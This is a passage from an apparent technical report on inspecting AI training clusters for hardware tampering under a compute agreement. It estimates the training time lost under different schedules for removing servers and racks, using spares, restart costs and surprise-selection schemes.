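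A smaller sample may also be enough. Cankaya argues that a cheater who wants to stay hidden will hold back once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty is severe, a 50% chance of detection might deter them. Inspectors would then need to sample 69 servers instead of 299, and removing them one at a time would lose 0.5% of the run.

### Losses operators already accept

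Salpekar and colleagues consider ordinary restarts good enough at 32,000 GPUs, where Meta loses 3–5% of its GPU time to them. They call an effective training time of 44% unacceptable and describe the 80% they expect from elastic training as not ideal. The most lost time Meta would accept therefore seems to be somewhere between 5% and 20%, well above what a modest inspection program would take.

Reflection's 21.9-day run lost more. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives its goodput as 77.0%, meaning that 23% of the elapsed time contributed nothing to the finished model. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days of that lost time, or 7.8% of the run. The same share of a 100-day run would cover more than 1,100 ten-minute stops. Two later training stages, on longer texts, had goodputs of 81% and 86%.

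Frequent failures can take up a significant share of a training run's time even when each recovery is fast. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering training jobs after failures, considers a cluster of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every 14 minutes. If each recovery took 88 seconds, the cluster would lose 10.6% of its time. One 88-second stop a day for an inspection would add 0.1 percentage points to that loss.

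Operators tolerate failures because they can't avoid them, and they spend heavily to reduce them, so they may resist an inspection program even if it would waste much less training time. But a 1% loss would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, since effective training time in Meta's 32,000-GPU run varied between 95% and 97%.

### Seven schedules for the same run

The next table compares inspection programs of different sizes. In the third column, the operator stops the run for ten minutes for each server or batch. In the fourth, inspectors wait up to four hours for a failure to stop the run, and the operator makes a separate stop only if no failure occurs in that time. The elastic training column gives a range, from small groups like Google's slices to large replicas like Meta's.

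| Schedule | Servers examined | Separate stops | Waiting for a failure | Elastic training | Servers away at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 14 | 0.10% | Under 0.001% | 0.01–0.02% | Up to 1 |
| One a day | 100 | 0.69% | 0.006% | 0.05–0.18% | 2 |
| One every 8 hours | 299 | 2.1% | 0.02% | 0.16–0.52% | 6 |
| Weekly batches of 20 | 299 | 0.10% | Under 0.001% | Little or no gain | 20 |
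| One batch | 299 | 0.007% | Under 0.001% | Little or no gain | 299 |
| 299 every 30 days, one at a time | 997 | 6.9% | 0.06% | 0.5–1.7% | 20 |
| 299 every 30 days, in batches of 20 | 997 | 0.35% | 0.003% | Little or no gain | 20 |

*Own calculation of time lost in a 100-day run on 12,500 servers, with a failure every 50 minutes, a two-day turnaround and a spare for every server. The last weekly batch has 19 servers.*

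The absences themselves reduce the cluster's capacity only slightly. If 299 servers are away for two days each, the cluster loses 0.05%, whether they leave together or separately. With 997 servers, it loses 0.16%.

The table shows almost no loss from removing all 299 servers in one batch because it leaves out the spares. An operator who bought 299 servers just for that day would expand the cluster by 2.4%. If those servers sat idle for the rest of the run, the single batch would waste more computing power than 299 separate stops. Weekly batches of 20 avoid most of this waste because they can all use the same spares. A large operator may already have that many spares.

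The run could absorb a repeat of the full sample every 30 days only if inspectors used batches or waited for failures. Stopping separately for every server would take up almost a week of the 100 days, while stopping every two days for a batch of 20 would take up about eight hours in total.

With a faster method of replacing servers, even separate removals would delay training very little. *TrainMover* describes a system developed at Alibaba and several universities that replaces a machine while the job is running. Like LiveR, the system prepares the new machine and its connections in the background. Training then pauses only while the departing machine copies its part of the model to its replacement and the system switches over the few changed connections.

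On up to 1,024 GPUs, this pause lasted less than 20 seconds, while restarting the whole job took almost 300. Moving many machines hardly lengthened the pause. In smaller tests, moving between 4% and 33% of the GPUs at once took at most 6.15 seconds. With machines moved every ten minutes, the 1,024-GPU job still spent 97% of its time training, compared with 42% when it was restarted in the ordinary way.

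If a replacement also took 20 seconds on 100,000 accelerators, 299 separate removals would take up 0.07% of the run. Setting aside 1% of the run would allow 4,320 removals, covering over a third of the cluster. *TrainMover* assumes a constant pause when it projects savings for up to 128,000 GPUs, on the grounds that only the departing machine's neighbors have to reconnect. But Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs revealed delays its engineers had not expected, so an agreement shouldn't rely on 20 seconds until someone has achieved it at that scale.

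### Sealed racks

If inspectors can only remove whole 72-accelerator racks, they need to examine about 266 of the same cluster's 1,389 racks. Suppose that 8.6% of the racks, or 119, are spares, as in the design with only spare racks that Quirk and colleagues studied. About 61 of these would be replacing broken racks at any time, leaving about 58 available. Removing 266 racks at once would leave the run about 200 racks short, and it would have to wait until most of the removed racks came back.

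At 20 racks a day, the inspection would take about two weeks. The cluster has 58 free spares on average, which is enough to cover the racks being inspected if any spare can replace any rack, as with Google's cubes. Such a cluster would practically never run short with 20 racks out for a day, and would be short less than 1% of the time with 40 out.

Meta's design has less room for inspections because each zone of 256 racks has its own 22 spares. A cluster of this size would have between five and six zones, and inspectors would take three or four racks a day from each. If any one zone runs short of racks, the whole run stops. Under the sparing model, the run would be short of racks about 7% of the time during those two weeks, compared with 0.5% without inspections. It would lose about 20 hours to these shortages, compared with about two hours for the 14 stops.

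| Schedule for 266 racks | Lost to stops | Lost waiting for racks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Under 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 a day for two weeks | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 10 a day for four weeks | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 a day for three months | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

*Own calculation for a 100-day run, using Meta's planning values, ten-minute stops, separate spares in each zone and one day per inspection. The waiting time is the increase over a run without inspections.*

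Of these schedules, inspecting ten racks a day loses the least training time. Larger batches too often exhaust the spares in a zone, while smaller ones require too many stops. Halting the entire run for a day to inspect all 266 racks loses only slightly more time than spreading the work over two weeks. It also gives the owner no time to react between batches, but inspectors would have to finish in a day. If tampering affects every accelerator in a rack, they can examine one per rack, which would take 532 hours of work at Shavit's two hours per chip. Examining all 72 accelerators in every rack would take over 38,000 hours.

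Longer inspections would change the ranking. If each rack were away for two days instead of one, inspecting 20 a day would keep 40 out at once. The run would be short of racks more than 40% of the time and would lose nearly six days, whereas halting it to inspect all 266 racks together would lose two. The length of an inspection therefore matters a great deal with sealed racks and separate zones, but hardly at all with single servers, as long as there are enough spares.

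### Which assumptions matter most

Removing one server a day loses 0.71% of the run if each stop lasts ten minutes and a spare is always ready. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Time or capacity lost |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71% |
| Each replacement takes 20 seconds | 0.04% |
| Each restart takes 30 minutes | 2.1% |
| Slow running after each restart loses another 33 minutes | 3.0% |
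| One stop in five needs a second restart | 0.85% |
| Each server is away for two weeks instead of two days | 0.81% |
| Inspected servers never return | 1.1% |
| Five returned servers each slow the run for a week | 1.9% |
| For one removal in 100, no spare is available for two days | 2.7% |
| No spare is ever available | The run makes no progress |

*Own calculation for one server a day over 100 days. Each faulty server slows the run by 50 minutes a day, as in the example from Amazon.*

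The inspection rate a run could absorb depends most on whether spares are available. If an operator has no spare and no elastic training, a single day-long removal uses up a 1% budget, and with daily removals the run would never resume. Even if a spare were missing for only one removal in 100, that removal could stop the run for longer than all the others combined. A two-day wait is the worst case and applies mainly to an operator with very few machines in reserve. On a large cluster, another machine would probably come back from repair within hours.

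Among operators with spares, the biggest difference is how long a restart disrupts training. *TrainMover* reports an average of 6.47 minutes for production jobs on 8,192 GPUs at a large cloud provider. Stopping the job took half a minute, rescheduling it took a minute and a half, and starting it again took nearly four and a half. At that speed, removing a server every day would lose 0.47% of the run. If other clusters also run as slowly after a restart as Reflection's did, the loss would rise to 3.0%.

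Servers that come back with faults are a smaller risk if someone notices the fault soon. Reflection puts every repaired server through an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours, which stresses the processors and the connections between them. The simulator built by Pattabiraman and colleagues includes the chance that repair leaves a server's fault unresolved, and it can retire servers that fail repeatedly. An operator with such a rule might want to exempt faults caused by inspections, because otherwise it could retire sound machines.

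If inspectors never return a server, the cluster shrinks by one server a day. On average, each of the 100 servers misses half the run, so the cluster loses 0.4% of its capacity over the run. The operator also needs 100 spares instead of two or three. If a laboratory keeps only one accelerator from each server and the operator has replacements in stock, the loss falls to 0.05%.

With elastic training, the loss also depends on whether the inspected servers belong to the same replica. A random batch of 20 would hit about ten of Meta's 12 replicas, so the operator might as well restart the whole run. But if inspectors took 25 servers from a single replica, the other 11 replicas could continue. Visiting each replica once would cover 300 servers in 12 visits and lose about 0.02% of the run, compared with 0.08% for 12 full restarts.

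Sampling one replica at a time need not weaken detection, as long as inspectors visit every replica. Suppose an owner confines 125 tampered servers to one replica of about 1,040 servers. When inspectors visit that replica and examine 25 servers at random, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If they chose a replica at random each time, they would have a 35% chance of never reaching that one in 12 visits. They would also need to repeat some visits, because otherwise an owner could safely tamper with any replica they had already inspected.

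The spares have to be in the same building as the machines they replace. Salpekar and colleagues put all GPUs of a replica in the same building, because messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Each of Meta's four buildings would therefore need its own 25 spares, unless the inspected machines could return before the replica resumed training.

### The risk of a failed restart

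Operators could object that average restart times understate the risk, because a healthy run stopped for inspection might fail to restart. In Reflection's run, almost one in five recoveries ended in another crash before training returned to full speed.

Smaller clusters have had worse experiences. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that when training stopped on its 504-GPU cluster, software tried to restart it about every 11 minutes. Training resumed in only four of 12 such series of retries, which included 73 attempts in total. Manual restarts succeeded even less often, in 12.5% of cases. The longest interruption lasted 53 hours, which is 2.2% of a 100-day run and as long as 318 ordinary stops combined. One interruption of that length would take more training time than inspecting 299 servers one at a time.

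Supporters of inspections can reply that large runs already restart often. With a failure every 50 minutes, the 100-day run would restart about 2,900 times. One inspection a day would add 100 stops, or 3.5% more. Restarts after planned stops should also fail less often, because the run was healthy beforehand.

The reply is convincing for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. If even one restart in 100 led to a two-day outage, the run would have 29 such outages and would take far longer than 100 days. An operator who can train at that scale must already have made long outages very rare. Suppose that restarts that go wrong delay the run by five days in total, which would be a poor record. That delay averages two and a half minutes per restart over 2,900 restarts, so 100 inspections would add about four hours, or 0.17% of the run.

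The objection is much stronger for the 504-GPU cluster. Its training sessions ended abnormally every 56 hours on average, which would mean about 43 restarts in 100 days. A daily inspection would more than triple that number. Restarts on this cluster often failed, and it had only three spare servers. A weekly inspection during working hours would be more reasonable.

Reflection's later records suggest that automation can greatly reduce the risk. Reflection recorded 99 failures while using about 10,500 GPUs for reinforcement learning, and its software resolved 89 of them without help. Automatic recovery failed outright in two cases, and staff restored service. Many of the failures were in machines that only generated answers, which are easier to replace than machines that update the model.

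### Surprise and cheap scheduling

In the schedules in the table that lose the least time, inspectors wait until a failure stops the run. For 299 servers, this reduces the loss from two days to under half an hour. But if inspectors name a server and then wait for a failure, its owner has an average of 50 minutes to hide evidence.

The harm from the delay depends on what the inspectors are looking for. If they are looking for broken seals or damage to a chip, they only have to watch the server until it is removed, because the owner can't repair such traces without touching the machine. Software evidence is more vulnerable because the owner may be able to reinstall clean firmware or delete logs over the network in minutes, even with an inspector standing next to the server.

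Inspectors could avoid giving that warning by keeping their choice secret until the next failure stops the run. They would draw the server in advance and put its number in a sealed envelope or an encrypted message. After they revealed the number, the operator would restart the run without that server. Afterwards, both sides could confirm that the inspectors had made their choice beforehand.

This works only if the operator can replace any server without preparing for that particular one. *TrainMover* describes one way to do this. Most machines in a large training job do nearly the same work on different data or different parts of the model. A standby therefore has to rehearse at most three roles (handling the beginning, middle and end of the model) before it can take over from any machine. With one standby for the failed server and another for the inspected one, the operator wouldn't need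 to know the inspectors' choice in advance.

An owner could still try to influence which servers are available when inspectors choose, for example by sending tampered machines to repair shortly before a visit or keeping them among the spares. Inspectors would therefore have to draw from a complete list that includes machines in repair and in reserve. Servers outside the run are also the least disruptive to inspect, since removing them doesn't interrupt training.

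The date of a visit matters as well as the choice of server, because an owner who knows the date weeks ahead can undo any tampering that leaves no permanent marks. Removing a batch at a random time loses no more training time than removing one on a fixed weekday, unless the operator's staff respond slowly at night. With daily removals, inspectors would practically have to live near the data center, so their arrival would no longer warn anyone.

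If secrecy isn't possible, inspectors could insist on stopping the run immediately for a random tenth of the removals and wait for a failure before making the rest. About 30 of the 299 servers would leave the run without notice, and stopping for them would use up 0.2% of the run. Those 30 would give inspectors a 26% chance of catching an owner who had tampered with 1% of the servers, even if the owner cleaned up all the other servers in time.
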